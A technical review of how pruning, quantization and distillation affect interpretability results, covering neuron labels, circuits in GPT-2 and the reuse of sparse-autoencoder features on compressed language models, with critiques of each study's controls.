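Suppose the images contain 10 million pixels, and 200,000 of them show dogs. The channel's marked pixels are 0.5% of all pixels, or 50,000. If 20,000 of those marked pixels show dogs, the union is 50,000 + 200,000 − 20,000 = 230,000, and the ratio is 20,000 / 230,000, or 0.087. The channel therefore counts as a dog detector, although 60% of its marked pixels aren't on dogs and it misses 90% of the dog pixels. The standard is lenient, but a channel is unlikely to meet it by chance. If the 50,000 marked pixels were scattered at random, about 1,000 would fall on dogs, for a ratio of 0.004.

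A fixed cut-off makes some labels fragile. If 12,500 of the marked pixels show dogs, the ratio is 0.053 and the channel counts as interpretable. If retraining lowers that number to 11,500, the ratio falls to 0.048 and the channel loses its label, although the channel has hardly changed.

Like the class selectivity index, the label does not depend on the scale of a channel's activations. The threshold in step 2 adapts to each channel, so the label can stay the same even if pruning has made the channel much weaker.

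### Labels in a heavily pruned ResNet-50

Frankle and Bau considered whether pruning might make a network easier to interpret by removing unnecessary weights, make it harder to interpret by forcing it to represent its concepts with fewer weights, or make no difference.

They trained three ResNet-50 networks on ImageNet from different random starting weights. In each round they removed the 20% of remaining weights with the smallest magnitudes, rewound the rest to their values from early in training, as in the lottery ticket procedure, and retrained. They then dissected the 2,048 channels in the last group of layers, where they expected channels to represent objects and scenes.

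Their results favour the third possibility. The numbers of interpretable channels and different concepts stayed about level until 16.8% of the weights were left, and accuracy matched the original network's up to the same point. All three declined with further pruning, and accuracy was about one percentage point lower when 10% of the weights were left. In the one network for which they report types of concept separately, objects and scenes varied more than simpler concepts and were more likely to disappear under extreme pruning.

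The labels of individual channels were much less stable than the total number of interpretable channels. After pruning removed 89% of the weights, nearly 80% of the originally interpretable channels were still interpretable, and about 70% of those matched the same concept as before. So out of every 100 channels with a label in the original network, about 56 kept it, 24 matched a different concept, and 20 no longer matched any. The total had barely fallen, so other channels must have become interpretable. Applying the original labels to the pruned network would be wrong for about 44 of every 100 labelled channels, even though the two networks were almost equally accurate.

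The 80% figure is weaker evidence of continuity than the 70% figure, because some channels would stay interpretable by coincidence. For example, if half the channels in each network were interpretable and the two networks were unrelated, about half of the originally interpretable channels would still be interpretable in the compressed network. Matching labels are harder to explain by coincidence. Broden has many concepts, so a channel would rarely get the same label in two unrelated networks unless a few labels were very common.

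### What retraining alone would change

Pruning may not have caused all these changes. Frankle and Bau retrained each network almost from the beginning, and the neurons in an unpruned network might also change labels after that much retraining, particularly if the network saw the training images in a different order. They do not report a comparison with a retrained, unpruned network.

The missing control is to rewind the unpruned network to the same early point, retrain it with all its weights and dissect it again. If about 56% of the labels survived, the changes in the pruned network would be no more than retraining normally causes. If 90% survived, pruning would be responsible for most of those changes. Some labels would probably change even without pruning, because channels close to the 0.05 cut-off can cross it after a small shift.

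The closest available evidence concerns predictions rather than neurons. *Lost in Pruning* (Liebenwein, Baykal and colleagues, 2021) compared pruned versions of ResNet-20, a small image classifier, with their unpruned parent network and with an unpruned network trained separately. The researchers hid all but the 10% of pixels in each image that were most informative for the parent. The pruned networks could still classify these images confidently, but the separate network could not. When the researchers added random noise to the images, the pruned networks' predictions also agreed with the parent's more often than the separate network's did.

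Pruned networks evidently inherit much from their parent networks. But this comparison can't replace the missing control, because the separate network began from different random weights and would probably differ from the parent much more than a network retrained from the parent's own early weights would. Liebenwein and colleagues also fine-tuned their pruned networks instead of rewinding them, which should make it easier for a pruned network to retain its earlier behavior.

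Frankle and Bau note two further limits. First, they removed individual weights, so all 2,048 channels remained. Deleting whole channels might leave less room for separate concepts, or the deleted channels might never have been needed, in which case a larger share of the remaining ones would be interpretable. Second, fine-tuning might preserve more labels than rewinding does. Both limits matter for a model such as Nemotron Nano 2, whose developers deleted whole neurons and then continued training.

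### More interpretable neurons without any training

The share of interpretable neurons can rise with pruning even when the network has not been retrained after its weights were reset. Khan, Oikarinen and Weng (2023), in *Concept-Monitor*, trained a ResNet-18 on CIFAR-10 and removed 40% of the remaining weights in each round. After each round, they reset the surviving weights to their initial random values and labelled the neurons before training again. The share of interpretable neurons in the last group of layers increased as pruning continued, although the only difference between rounds was that more of the random weights were zero.

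Khan and colleagues labelled neurons with CLIP-Dissect instead of network dissection. CLIP-Dissect compares a neuron's activations across the Broden images with how well each concept word fits those images, as scored by a model trained on both pictures and text. The two methods have different cut-offs, so their counts aren't comparable.

Many of the new labels were simple, such as colours, while texture labels became rarer. Khan and colleagues suggest that the choice of which weights to remove carries information from training, so pruning is itself partly a form of learning. This is plausible, because the reset network keeps nothing else from its earlier training. But a neuron with very few connections left may respond to a single colour just because it receives little other input. Removing the same number of weights from each layer at random would distinguish between these explanations,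 but *Concept-Monitor* does not report this control.

The number of interpretable neurons is a poor measure of how well a network performs. In a separate experiment on photographs of scenes, Khan and colleagues added a term to the training loss that encourages neurons to cover many concepts. ResNet-50's accuracy hardly changed (49.1% without the term and 49.3% with it), but the number of interpretable neurons in the layer they examined fell from 544 to 361. In ResNet-18, the number rose from 106 to 148 with the term.

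### Different concepts for the same diagnosis

Another approach is to find which concepts in a network's internal activity best predict the answer. In *Exploring the Lottery Ticket Hypothesis with Explainability Methods*, Ghosh and Batmanghelich (2023) did this for networks that classify skin lesions and bird species. They estimated how strongly each concept was present in the network's internal representation of an image, then trained a simple classifier to predict the diagnosis or species from these scores. The table lists the three concepts with the highest weights for malignant lesions.

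| Network weights left | Top three concepts for "malignant" |
|---|---|
| 100% | Blue-whitish veil, irregular streaks, regression structures |
| 90% | Atypical pigment network, blue-whitish veil, irregular dots and globules |
| 72.9% | Irregular streaks, atypical pigment network, regression structures |
| 23% | Atypical pigment network, typical pigment network, irregular streaks |

Ghosh and Batmanghelich point out that a typical pigment network is not a clinical sign of malignancy. In the unpruned model, it was the top concept for *benign* lesions. A doctor who had approved the unpruned model because of its top three concepts would have good reason to review the smallest pruned model.

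However, the changes don't follow a steady trend. Two of the original concepts, irregular streaks and regression structures, dropped out of the list at 90% and came back at 72.9%. Small differences between fits could cause such swaps, especially if several concepts often occur together and have similar weights. Repeating the analysis on several unpruned networks would show how much the list varies without pruning. The simple classifier also shows which concepts can be used to predict the diagnosis from the network's activity, but the network itself may not use the same ones.

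Any change in the bird classifier's concepts also came with a drop in accuracy, from 84.8% to 48% by the time about 28% of its weights were left. A network that has lost that much accuracy has probably changed internally in many ways.

### Counting neurons in quantized language models

Quantization leaves every neuron in place, which makes it easy to compare neurons one by one. Two studies of language models compare totals instead.

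Singh and Sajjad (2025), in *Interpreting the Effects of Quantization on LLMs*, counted dead and salient neurons in the first, middle and last blocks of several models at three levels of precision. A neuron is dead if its activation stays between −0.1 and 0.1 on every input. For OPT-6.7B, which uses a different activation function, the activation must be exactly zero on every input. A neuron is salient if its integrated-gradients attribution is above 80% of the highest in its layer on at least one yes-or-no question from BoolQ. The table gives the total number of salient neurons in the three blocks and the share of dead neurons in the first block, where most of the dead neurons were.

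| Model | Salient, 16-bit | Salient, 8-bit | Salient, 4-bit | Dead, 16-bit | Dead, 8-bit | Dead, 4-bit |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Phi-2 | 966 | 1,154 | 1,104 | 21.51% | 21.52% | 21.46% |
| Llama-2-7B | 1,280 | 1,279 | 1,393 | 0.05% | 0.04% | 0.05% |
| Qwen2.5-3B | 4,693 | 5,100 | 4,942 | 0% | 0% | 0% |
| Qwen2.5-7B | 4,111 | 3,878 | 3,765 | 0% | 0% | 0% |
| Mistral-7B | 1,487 | 1,479 | 1,113 | 0.02% | 0.01% | 0.02% |
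| OPT-6.7B | – | – | – | 23.35% | 23.45% | 23.43% |

The share of dead neurons hardly changed with precision. The number of salient neurons changed more, but in no consistent direction. Singh and Sajjad suggest that quantization increases the number of salient neurons in smaller models and lowers it in larger ones. This is tentative, because they tested only five models and one of them, Llama-2-7B, doesn't fit the pattern. They conclude that none of the changes is drastic enough to discourage using quantization.

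The total number of salient neurons can stay almost the same while the neurons themselves change. Llama-2-7B had 1,280 salient neurons at 16 bits and 1,279 at 8 bits, but the number in the first block fell from 66 to 52, while the other two blocks gained 13 between them. At least 14 neurons must have stopped being salient, and in theory all 1,280 could have. Mistral-7B had a larger shift. At 4 bits, its first block had 142 salient neurons instead of 513, while its middle block had slightly more than before.

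Under Singh and Sajjad's definition of salience, the number of salient neurons can also change when most neurons have not. If the strongest neuron in a layer doubles its attribution, the cut-off doubles too, and others fall below it. Lists of the neurons that qualified at each precision would be more useful than the totals, because the Jaccard overlap between those lists could be compared with the overlap between two samples of questions on the same model.

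Wang, Wang and colleagues (2025), in *Through a Compressed Lens*, studied neurons that help language models recall facts, such as who someone's father is. They scored each feed-forward neuron by how much it increases the log-probability of the correct answer. Using the score of the 300th-ranked neuron in the original model as a threshold, they counted how many neurons in the quantized model scored above it. In both Qwen2.5-7B and Llama-3-8B, the quantized model had fewer such neurons than the original, and most of the drop was in the last layers.

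This result also doesn't show which neurons changed. If quantization lowered every neuron's score by 10%, fewer would pass the fixed cut-off, but the top 300 would still be the same neurons in the same order. Wang and colleagues also examined only four types of fact, which they chose because accuracy on them had dropped noticeably, so the count may not fall for facts that the quantized models still recall well.

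### Following known components through compression

Few studies appear to check whether the labels given to individual neurons in a language model still fit after compression. *Revisiting Large Language Model Pruning using Neuron Semantic Attribution* (2025) comes close. It links neurons to the words that activate them in customer reviews, and reports that neurons responded less to words such as "badly" after pruning, although the most influential words still activated them substantially. Other recent work examines larger components, such as attention heads.

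The most detailed example uses the GPT-2 name task again, where the right answer is "Mary" and the wrong one is "John". Earlier research traced the model's ability to choose the right name to a circuit of 26 attention heads, including the name-copying heads and their backups. Faumi and Sumanathilaka (2026), in *Mechanistic Failure Modes of Weight Pruning in Transformer Language Models*, pruned GPT-2 in several ways without retraining it and examined the circuit. The table shows the results with 30% of the heads or feed-forward neurons removed. The margin is the right name's logit minus the wrong name's, and perplexity is measured on simple children's stories.

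| Removed | Right name preferred | Average margin | Perplexity |
|---|---|---|---|
| Nothing | 94.8% | 2.94 | 11.5 |
| Heads with the smallest weights | 51.4% | 0.20 | 23.4 |
| Random heads | 36.4% | −0.71 | 140.1 |
| Random neurons | 35.6% | −0.90 | 102.1 |
| Neurons with the smallest weights | 17.7% | −2.48 | 74.6 |

Removing the neurons with the smallest weights left all 26 heads in place, but the model now ranked the wrong name above the right one more than 80% of the time. The heads that normally copy "Mary" now copied "John" instead, and one of them gave 60% of its attention to the wrong name and 12% to the right one. Checking that the heads had survived would not have revealed this change. A label such as "copies the name that should come next" would be wrong in the pruned model, although "copies a name" would still be correct.

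Faumi and Sumanathilaka explain the reversal by saying that magnitude pruning removes the largest neurons, which carry information about names and positions. This contradicts their description of the method, which removes the neurons with the smallest weights. Some heads in the circuit normally suppress the repeated name, and their contribution fell to 21% of its original value. A simpler explanation may be that, with that suppression weakened, the copying heads favour "John" because it appears twice in the prompt. The random deletions also gave negative margins, which suggests that damaging this model often makes it favour the wrong name.

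The two selection methods also affect different layers, since the magnitude method ranks neurons across the whole model while the random method removes 30% from each layer. Each condition was run only once. The study does show clearly that perplexity can mislead, since it was much better for the model with the reversed circuit than for the one with random heads removed. The study is weaker evidence against ordinary accuracy tests, because a test on the name task would have exposed the problem immediately.

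Components larger than single neurons can keep their importance even when accuracy falls. In *Mechanistically Interpreting Compression in Vision-Language Models*, Elluru, Singh and colleagues (2026) compressed the image-processing parts of two models that answer questions about pictures. Before and after compression, they ranked attention and feed-forward components by how much each one's output helped restore the right answer after a change to the picture, then compared the rankings.

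| Model | Compression | Overlap of 25 most important | Rank correlation among them | Overlap of 25 least important |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| BLIP-VQA | Wanda, 50% of weights removed | 0.72 | 0.69 | 0.56 |
| BLIP-VQA | 4-bit quantization | 0.76 | 0.51 | 0.16 |
| LLaVA | Wanda, 50% of weights removed | 0.76 | 0.76 | 0.44 |
| LLaVA | 4-bit quantization | 0.80 | 0.47 | 0.12 |

An overlap between 0.72 and 0.80 means that about 21 or 22 of the 25 most important components stayed the same. Elluru and colleagues' conclusion that pruning preserves circuits better than quantization holds for the order of the components and for the ones that matter least, but quantization kept slightly more of the top 25. Quantization also reduced accuracy less, even though it preserved the order of the components less well. On questions about text in images, LLaVA scored 47.9% originally, 45.6% after quantization and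 42.0% after pruning.

Pruning can change how models refuse harmful requests. *Towards Understanding and Improving Refusal in Compressed Models via Mechanistic Interpretability* (2025) examines a direction in a model's activations that is linked to refusal. Pruning shifted both the direction and the place in the model where it was found, and the paper identifies this as the source of the pruned models' loss of safety. Elluru and colleagues also report a sharp drop in genuine refusals after pruning. *Hierarchical Safety Realignment* (2025) looks for safety-critical neurons among those that pruning removed, rather than testing whether the surviving neurons still do the same job.

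Distillation can have equally uneven effects. *What Survives Distillation?* (2026) compares GPT-2 with DistilGPT-2, a smaller model with fewer layers, and finds that some circuits survived while others collapsed. It suggests that circuits survived if their critical steps fit into the remaining layers, but this explanation needs testing on other pairs of models.

### Equal accuracy, different answers

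Neuron labels may no longer hold in a compressed model even if it is as accurate as the original. Two models with the same accuracy can give different answers, and if the compressed model's answers have changed, something inside it has changed too.

In *Selective Brain Damage*, Hooker, Courville and colleagues (2019) compared 30 unpruned ResNet-50 networks with 30 pruned ones at each level of sparsity. They pruned the networks during training by removing the weights with the smallest magnitudes. For every ImageNet test image, they found the most frequently predicted class in each group of 30 and checked whether the two groups agreed. They also tested whether accuracy on each of the 1,000 classes had changed by more or less than overall accuracy.

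| Weights removed | Change in accuracy (points) | Classes with a significant change | Images with a different answer |
|---|---|---|---|
| 10% | −0.02 | 51 | 3.34% |
| 30% | −0.2 | 69 | – |
| 50% | −0.8 | 145 | – |
| 70% | −1.7 | 317 | – |
| 90% | −4.1 | 582 | 10.27% |

At 90% sparsity, pruning clearly affected some classes more than others. Accuracy on "muzzle" fell by 16.9 points, while accuracy on "CD player" rose by 4.7. At 10% sparsity, Hooker and colleagues found significant changes in 51 classes, about as many as chance would produce. Each test used a 5% significance level, so 1,000 tests would produce about 50 false positives even if pruning had no effect.

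The 3.34% of images with a different answer also needs a baseline: how often two groups of unpruned networks would disagree. If half of all trained networks call an image a cat and the other half call it a dog, the most frequent answer in a group of 30 depends on chance, and two unpruned groups would often differ. Such close votes are likely among the affected images, because they were harder than average for both pruned and unpruned networks, and many had wrong labels or showed several objects.

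Tropeano, Maistro and colleagues (2025), in *As easy as PIE*, repeated the experiment with text. They used eight pruning methods on two language models, BERT (a transformer) and BiLSTM (an older recurrent design), with 30 training runs per setting. For the methods that remove weights by magnitude in several rounds, the table shows the share of film reviews that the pruned and unpruned groups classified differently as positive or negative.

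| Model and retraining | 20% removed | 50% | 70% | 90% | 99% |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| BERT, fine-tuned | 3% | 10% | 14% | 13% | 50% |
| BERT, rewound | 4% | 9% | 11% | 12% | 50% |
| BiLSTM, fine-tuned | 5% | 5% | 5% | 5% | 5% |
| BiLSTM, rewound | 2% | 3% | 4% | 3% | 11% |

Disagreement mostly grew as more weights were removed from BERT, until the models apparently failed at 99%, but it was 5% at every pruning level for the fine-tuned BiLSTM. If missing weights were the main cause, removing 99% should change more answers than removing 20%. The extra training is a more likely cause for the BiLSTM, which is another reason to retrain an unpruned network before attributing a change in labels to pruning.

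Tropeano and colleagues also found that pruning lowered accuracy much more on the texts where the groups disagreed than on all texts. Part of this gap comes from selecting only texts where the groups disagreed. Suppose the groups disagree on 10% of the reviews and pruning lowers accuracy by 2 points. With only two possible answers, exactly one group is right on each disputed review. The unpruned group must be right on 60% of them and the pruned group on 40%, so a 2-point difference across all reviews becomes a 20-point difference on the disputed ones.

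Quantization without retraining avoids the problem of extra training, but it also changes answers. *Weight Pruning Amplifies Bias* (2026) cites work by Dutta and colleagues in which 5% to 13.6% of answers switched between right and wrong after quantization, although accuracy fell by less than 2%. Newly corrected answers must have offset most of the new errors.

Pruned models can also match the original on ordinary test data but fall behind on slightly different data. Liebenwein and colleagues measured the largest share of weights they could remove while staying within half a percentage point of the original network's accuracy, both on ordinary test images and on images altered by noise, blur, weather effects and similar changes.

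| Network and dataset | Ordinary images | Altered images |
|---|---|---|
| ResNet-20, CIFAR-10 | 84.9% | 66.7% |
| VGG-16, CIFAR-10 | 98.0% | 80.9% |
| Wide ResNet, CIFAR-10 | 98.0% | 95.7% |
| ResNet-18, ImageNet | 85.8% | 63.6% |

The figures for altered images are averages, and for some kinds of noise, almost any pruning made ResNet-20 noticeably worse than the original. When the researchers included some of the alterations in training and retraining, pruned networks performed much better on the others, though not on all of them. A label check that uses only clean images can miss such problems, just as an accuracy test can. A channel that still matches "dog" on the Broden pictures may no longer respond to dogs in fog or poor light, so the images used to check labels should resemble those the compressed model will process in use.

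## Reusing sparse-autoencoder features on a compressed model

A neuron label can mislead even in the original model, because many neurons in a language model respond to several unrelated things. Many researchers therefore describe features instead, which are directions in a layer's activations, each a particular mixture of neurons. They find features with a sparse autoencoder (SAE), a small extra network trained on the activations of one layer. Training SAEs takes a lot of computation, so someone who has compressed a model would like to reuse the original model's SAEs.

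### How a sparse autoencoder works

According to the superposition hypothesis, a network can represent more concepts than it has neurons by representing each concept as a direction across several neurons. Suppose a layer has two neurons and represents legal text as (1, 0), cooking as (0, 1) and French as (0.6, 0.8). Neuron 1 is active for both legal text and French, so neither label alone describes it.

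An SAE's encoder turns the layer's activations *a* into a much longer list of feature strengths *z*, most of them zero. Its decoder then rebuilds the activations by adding up the directions of the active features:

*z = σ(W_enc a + b_enc)*, *â = W_dec z + b_dec*

Here *σ* is a fixed function. Training reduces the reconstruction error, ‖*a − â*‖², while keeping the number of active features low. Many SAEs limit this number with a penalty on large strengths. Gao, Dupré la Tour and colleagues (2025), in *Scaling and Evaluating Sparse Autoencoders*, proposed a more direct method, now called TopK, which keeps the *k* strongest features and sets the rest to zero.

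In the example, suppose *k* is 1 and a French sentence gives the activations (3, 4). The strengths are 3 for legal text, 4 for cookery and 5 for French. The SAE keeps the French feature and rebuilds (3, 4) exactly.

Now suppose pruning lowers neuron 2's activation on the same sentence from 4 to 1. The feature strengths become 3 for legal text, 1 for cookery and 2.6 for French, so the SAE keeps only the legal feature and rebuilds the activations as (3, 0). This recovers 90% of their squared length (9 out of 10), but the wrong feature is active. Good reconstruction therefore doesn't guarantee that a feature still means what it did in the original model.

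### Perturbation energy

Gupte and colleagues use a quantity called perturbation energy to predict how much pruning will disturb an SAE. Perturbation energy is the average squared length of Δ*W x*, the shift in a layer's output on an input *x* when pruning changes its weights by Δ*W*:

*ε² = E[‖ΔW x‖²] = E[xᵀ ΔWᵀ ΔW x]*

Multiplied out, the last expression is a sum of terms *x_i x_j*, each times a fixed number from Δ*W*ᵀΔ*W*. Only the products *x_i x_j* vary between inputs, so only they need averaging. Collecting their averages in a matrix Σ = *E*[*x x*ᵀ] gives

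*ε² = tr(ΔW Σ ΔWᵀ)*

where tr, the trace, is the sum of a matrix's diagonal entries. The diagonal of Σ holds the mean square of each input, and the other entries hold the average products of pairs of inputs.

Suppose a neuron has weights of 1 and 0.5, and their inputs have mean squares of 0.04 and 4. Removing the weight of 1 causes a mean squared error of 1² × 0.04 = 0.04 in the neuron's weighted sum, while removing the weight of 0.5 causes an error of 0.5² × 4 = 1. Magnitude pruning removes the smaller weight, causing the error of 1. Wanda multiplies each weight's magnitude by the size of its input and removes the weight with the smallest product. Here that is the weight of 1, so the error is only 0.04.

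Wanda uses only the diagonal of Σ, so it can't detect weights whose effects cancel. If two inputs are always equal, with a mean square of 1, and their weights are 1 and −1, removing both weights changes nothing, but Wanda's estimates for them add up to 2. A third method, SparseGPT, uses all of Σ and can account for such pairs. The theory therefore predicts that SparseGPT will disturb an SAE least and magnitude pruning most, with Wanda in between.

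The link to SAE quality is an upper bound. If the SAE's output never moves more than *L* times as far as its input, then

*error after pruning ≤ error before pruning + (1 + L) ε*

where both errors are root-mean-square reconstruction errors. Pruning moves the activations that the SAE has to rebuild, which accounts for the 1, and it also moves the SAE's output, which accounts for the *L*.

The bound applies to reconstruction but not to which features are active. It also assumes that the change in the SAE's output is at most a fixed multiple of the change in its input. The SAEs in the main experiments probably break this assumption. They come from Gemma Scope, a public collection for Google's Gemma models, and use a function that jumps from zero to a positive value at a threshold. The output of TopK SAEs can also jump when one feature overtakes another, as in the French example. Gupte and colleagues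 don't discuss this problem. Perturbation energy may still be a useful guide for such SAEs, but support for this has to come from the experiments rather than the proof.

### Original, pruned and retrained autoencoders

The same group's earlier study, *On the transferability of Sparse Autoencoders for interpreting compressed models*, examined whether a pruned model needs a new SAE. The researchers used Wanda to remove half the weights of GPT-2 small and Gemma-2-2B. They then tested the original SAEs, pruned copies of those SAEs, and new SAEs trained on the pruned models.

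The spurious correlation removal test measures whether switching off SAE features has the intended effect. Suppose a classifier is trained to predict people's professions from a model's activations, but all the professors in its training data are men and all the nurses are women. It learns to rely on gender, so its accuracy on balanced data is 60%, compared with 90% for a classifier trained on balanced data. If switching off the SAE's gender features raises the first classifier's accuracy to 69%, that closes 9 points of the 30-point gap, and the SAE's score is 0.3.

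The table shows results for the residual stream (the running total that layers read from and add to) after layer 12 of the pruned Gemma model. The experimenters switched off ten features in the correlation test.

| SAE | Features active per token | Variance explained | Correlation removal |
|---|---|---|---|
| Original | 82 | 0.867 | 0.243 |
| Original, 25% of its weights removed | 89 | 0.867 | 0.245 |
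| Original, 50% of its weights removed | 87 | 0.828 | 0.222 |
| Trained on the pruned model | 4,659 | 0.883 | 0.047 |

The study concludes that retraining may be unnecessary, because the original SAE did about as well as the new one or better. But the new SAE is a weak baseline because it was hardly sparse, using over 50 times as many features per token. With so many active features, it is unsurprising that it explained slightly more variance and that switching off ten of them had little effect. A fair comparison would need a new SAE with about 80 active features per token.

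The study also tested every SAE only on pruned models, so it can't show how much worse the original SAE performs after the model is pruned, which matters more to someone deciding whether to reuse it.

The results for the feed-forward layers also have an inconsistent baseline. The model's loss with no SAE inserted should be the same whichever SAE is under test, but the study reports 5.06 for the original SAE and 3.13 for the other three. It probably tested the original SAE on a different model or different text. The residual-stream results don't have this discrepancy.

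### Keeping the SAE fixed

Gupte and colleagues supplied the missing baseline in 2026. They tested existing SAEs on four models, with between 70 million and 9 billion parameters, before and after pruning. They did not retrain the models or the SAEs. Their main results are for Gemma-2-2B, which has an SAE for each of its 26 layers. The table gives averages for the middle layers (9 to 17) at 50% sparsity.

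| Pruning method | Predictions preserved | Variance explained | Correlation removal | Selectivity | Perturbation energy |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 0.989 | 0.876 | 0.305 | 0.042 | 0 |
| Magnitude | 0.964 | 0.778 | 0.130 | 0.009 | 47.1 |
| Wanda | 0.989 | 0.851 | 0.240 | 0.030 | 21.2 |
| SparseGPT | 0.987 | 0.828 | 0.210 | 0.026 | 20.7 |

The "predictions preserved" score is 1 if replacing the activations with the SAE's reconstruction leaves the model's predictions unchanged, and 0 if the replacement does as much damage as setting all the activations to zero. The selectivity test switches off the features for one category, such as book reviews, and subtracts the average drop in accuracy on the other categories from the drop on the chosen one.

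After magnitude pruning, the prediction score was still 0.964, but correlation removal had fallen by more than half and selectivity by almost four-fifths. A researcher who checked only the prediction score might conclude that the SAE still worked well. That score changes so little partly because it is measured against setting all the activations to zero, which is a very low baseline. The decline was clearer in explained variance, where the share the SAE missed rose from 12% to 22%.

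Even with Wanda pruning, correlation removal fell by about a fifth in the middle layers. An SAE that has degraded this much may be good enough for exploring the model, but a researcher who needs to remove a specific concept should repeat the intervention on the pruned model.

The theory's main prediction holds fairly well. Magnitude pruning caused about twice the energy of the other methods and generally did the most damage. Gupte and colleagues say this ordering held in every layer and on every measure, but their detailed results include exceptions. In layer 23, for example, correlation removal rose from 0.386 to 0.431 after magnitude pruning, higher than with either other method.

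The finer prediction that SparseGPT should do better than Wanda often fails. SparseGPT produced slightly lower energy in the early, middle and late layers, but Wanda preserved more explained variance and had higher correlation-removal scores in all three groups. A 2% difference in energy, as in the middle layers, is probably too small to predict which SAE will work better. Perplexity didn't match the SAE results either, since SparseGPT damaged the language model less (a perplexity of 141, against 212 with Wanda) but preserved its SAEs less well.

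The next table gives correlation-removal scores for all four models, averaged over the layers tested.

| Model | Unpruned | Magnitude | Wanda | SparseGPT |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Pythia-70M | 0.073 | 0.005 | 0.015 | 0.032 |
| Gemma-2-2B | 0.284 | 0.182 | 0.250 | 0.230 |
| Gemma-2-9B | 0.324 | 0.231 | 0.292 | 0.271 |
| Mistral-7B | 0.363 | 0.363 | 0.381 | 0.362 |

The two Gemma models gave similar results. Pruning hardly affected Mistral's score, but that score is an average over only three layers, and Mistral's selectivity fell from 0.050 to 0.021 after magnitude pruning. Pythia's score was so low before pruning that its SAEs were already of little use for this task.

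### Are the middle layers more vulnerable?

Gupte and colleagues conclude that pruning harms SAEs most in the middle layers. They average the percentage change across eight measures, which hides differences between them. After magnitude pruning of Gemma-2-2B, correlation removal fell by 57% in the middle layers and 18% in the late ones. But explained variance fell slightly more in the late layers (13% against 11%), as did selectivity (83% against 79%). The evidence that pruning harms middle-layer SAEs most is therefore stronger for some uses of an SAE than for others.

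The middle layers also had the lowest perturbation energy. They could still be damaged more than the late layers because the formula measures only the shift caused by a layer's own missing weights, and assumes that the layer's input is unchanged. In a fully pruned model, the layer also receives altered activations from all the layers before it. Gupte and colleagues suggest that damage from the early layers accumulates in the middle ones. But the late layers come after even more pruned layers, so accumulation alone can't explain why they are damaged less. Gupte and colleagues suggest that late layers depend less on earlier ones, but acknowledge that their theory doesn't explain the pattern.

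Gupte and colleagues used the finding to prune early layers less. Sparsity rose from 20% in the first layer to 60% in the middle of the network and stayed there, for an average of 50%. This lowered Gemma-2-2B's perplexity from 212 to 148 with Wanda and from 141 to 98 with SparseGPT. They report only perplexity, so they still need to test whether the SAEs also work better, particularly since Wanda and SparseGPT ranked differently on perplexity and on SAE performance.

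### Training a new dictionary for each pruned model

Another way to study features is to train separate SAEs on the original and pruned models, then look for features that appear in both. Borobia, Seguí-Mas and Tormo-Carbó (2026), in *How Pruning Reshapes Features*, did this for Gemma 3 1B, Gemma 2 2B and Llama 3.2 1B. They pruned the models to at most 60% sparsity, by magnitude or with Wanda, and did not retrain them.

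They trained TopK SAEs on activations from a layer near the middle of each model. Each SAE had 64 active features per token and eight times as many features as the layer has dimensions, or 9,216 features for Gemma 3. They trained three to five SAEs for each condition, using different random seeds, which determine their starting weights.

To match features, they compared the directions in the SAEs' decoders by cosine similarity, which is 1 for identical directions and 0 for perpendicular ones. A feature from the original model counted as surviving if it and a feature from the pruned model were each other's closest match, with a similarity of at least 0.7. This test doesn't check whether the two features are active on the same text.

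The table shows the results for Gemma 3, whose perplexity was 64.2 before pruning.

| Weights removed | Perplexity, magnitude | Perplexity, Wanda | Features surviving, magnitude | Features surviving, Wanda |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 20% | 93.8 | 286 | 73.2% | 83.9% |
| 30% | 333 | 822 | 52.1% | 66.9% |
| 50% | over 1 million | 34,020 | – | 30.6% |
| 60% | over 1 million | 110,751 | 1.2% | 17.3% |

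More features survived with Wanda than with magnitude pruning in all three models. In Gemma 2 at 30% sparsity, 79.4% survived with Wanda and 21.3% with magnitude pruning. Borobia and colleagues say that Wanda also gave consistently better perplexity, but on Gemma 3 its perplexity was worse than magnitude pruning's at 20%, 30% and 40% sparsity. This is surprising because Wanda usually preserves language models better, and it may point to a problem with how the method was applied to Gemma 3. More of Gemma 3's features therefore survived under the method that did more damage to its predictions.

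### Do rare features survive best?

Borobia and colleagues' most striking claim is that rare features survive pruning better than frequent ones. They divided the original model's features into five equal groups by how often each was active. The table compares the survival rates of the rarest and most frequent groups.

| Model and pruning | Rarest fifth | Most frequent fifth |
|---|---|---|
| Gemma 3, magnitude 30% | 76.0% | 14.6% |
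| Gemma 3, Wanda 30% | 85.2% | 35.1% |
| Gemma 3, Wanda 50% | 65.2% | 0.6% |
| Gemma 2, Wanda 30% | 86.7% | 55.0% |
| Llama 3.2, Wanda 30% | 95.7% | 56.5% |
| Llama 3.2, magnitude 50% | 77.2% | 1.5% |

In 11 of 17 conditions, survival fell with each step from the rarest group of features to the most frequent. Borobia and colleagues suggest that frequent features carry generic information and depend on weights that many features share, so pruning is more likely to disrupt them. They describe pruning as a kind of feature selection that preserves specialised knowledge.

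Rare features may appear to survive pruning for a simpler reason, which the paper doesn't address. If the SAEs for the original and pruned models started from the same random weights, a feature that training hardly changed would match in both. Rare features receive fewer updates, so they could match because they stayed near their starting points.

A small calculation shows how easily this could happen. Suppose a feature starts as the same direction, of length 1, in both SAEs. Training then moves it a distance *r* in each SAE, in directions perpendicular to the starting direction and to each other. The cosine similarity afterwards is 1/(1 + *r*²), which is above 0.7 when *r* is below about 0.65, even though the two SAEs have learned nothing in common. If the features start in perpendicular directions and make exactly the same movement, the similarity is *r*²/(1 + *r*²), and *r* must be above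 about 1.53 for them to match at the same 0.7 threshold.

The study's own control fits the explanation that features match largely because the SAEs share starting weights. Borobia and colleagues found that only 1.1% to 3.9% of features matched between SAEs trained on the same model with different seeds, while up to 84% matched between SAEs trained on the original model and a pruned version. If the matches mainly reflected what the models had learned, two SAEs for the same model should match at least as well as SAEs for two different models. Borobia and colleagues instead treat the small figure as background noise and conclude that the much higher survival rates reflect genuine effects of pruning.

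Borobia and colleagues say they used seed 0 as the reference for comparisons between conditions, which suggests shared starting weights but doesn't establish them. Their code is public, so readers can check how the SAEs were initialised before relying on the survival rates. A more direct test would be to match the existing seed 0 SAE from the original model with the seed 1 SAE from the pruned one. If survival drops to a few per cent, the high rates came from the shared seed.

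In *Sparse Autoencoders Trained on the Same Data Learn Different Features*, Paulo and Belrose (2026) raise the same objection to a study that matched features between neighbouring layers of Gemma 2. They learned that every SAE in Gemma Scope had started from the same seed, and concluded that the matches probably depended on the shared seed.

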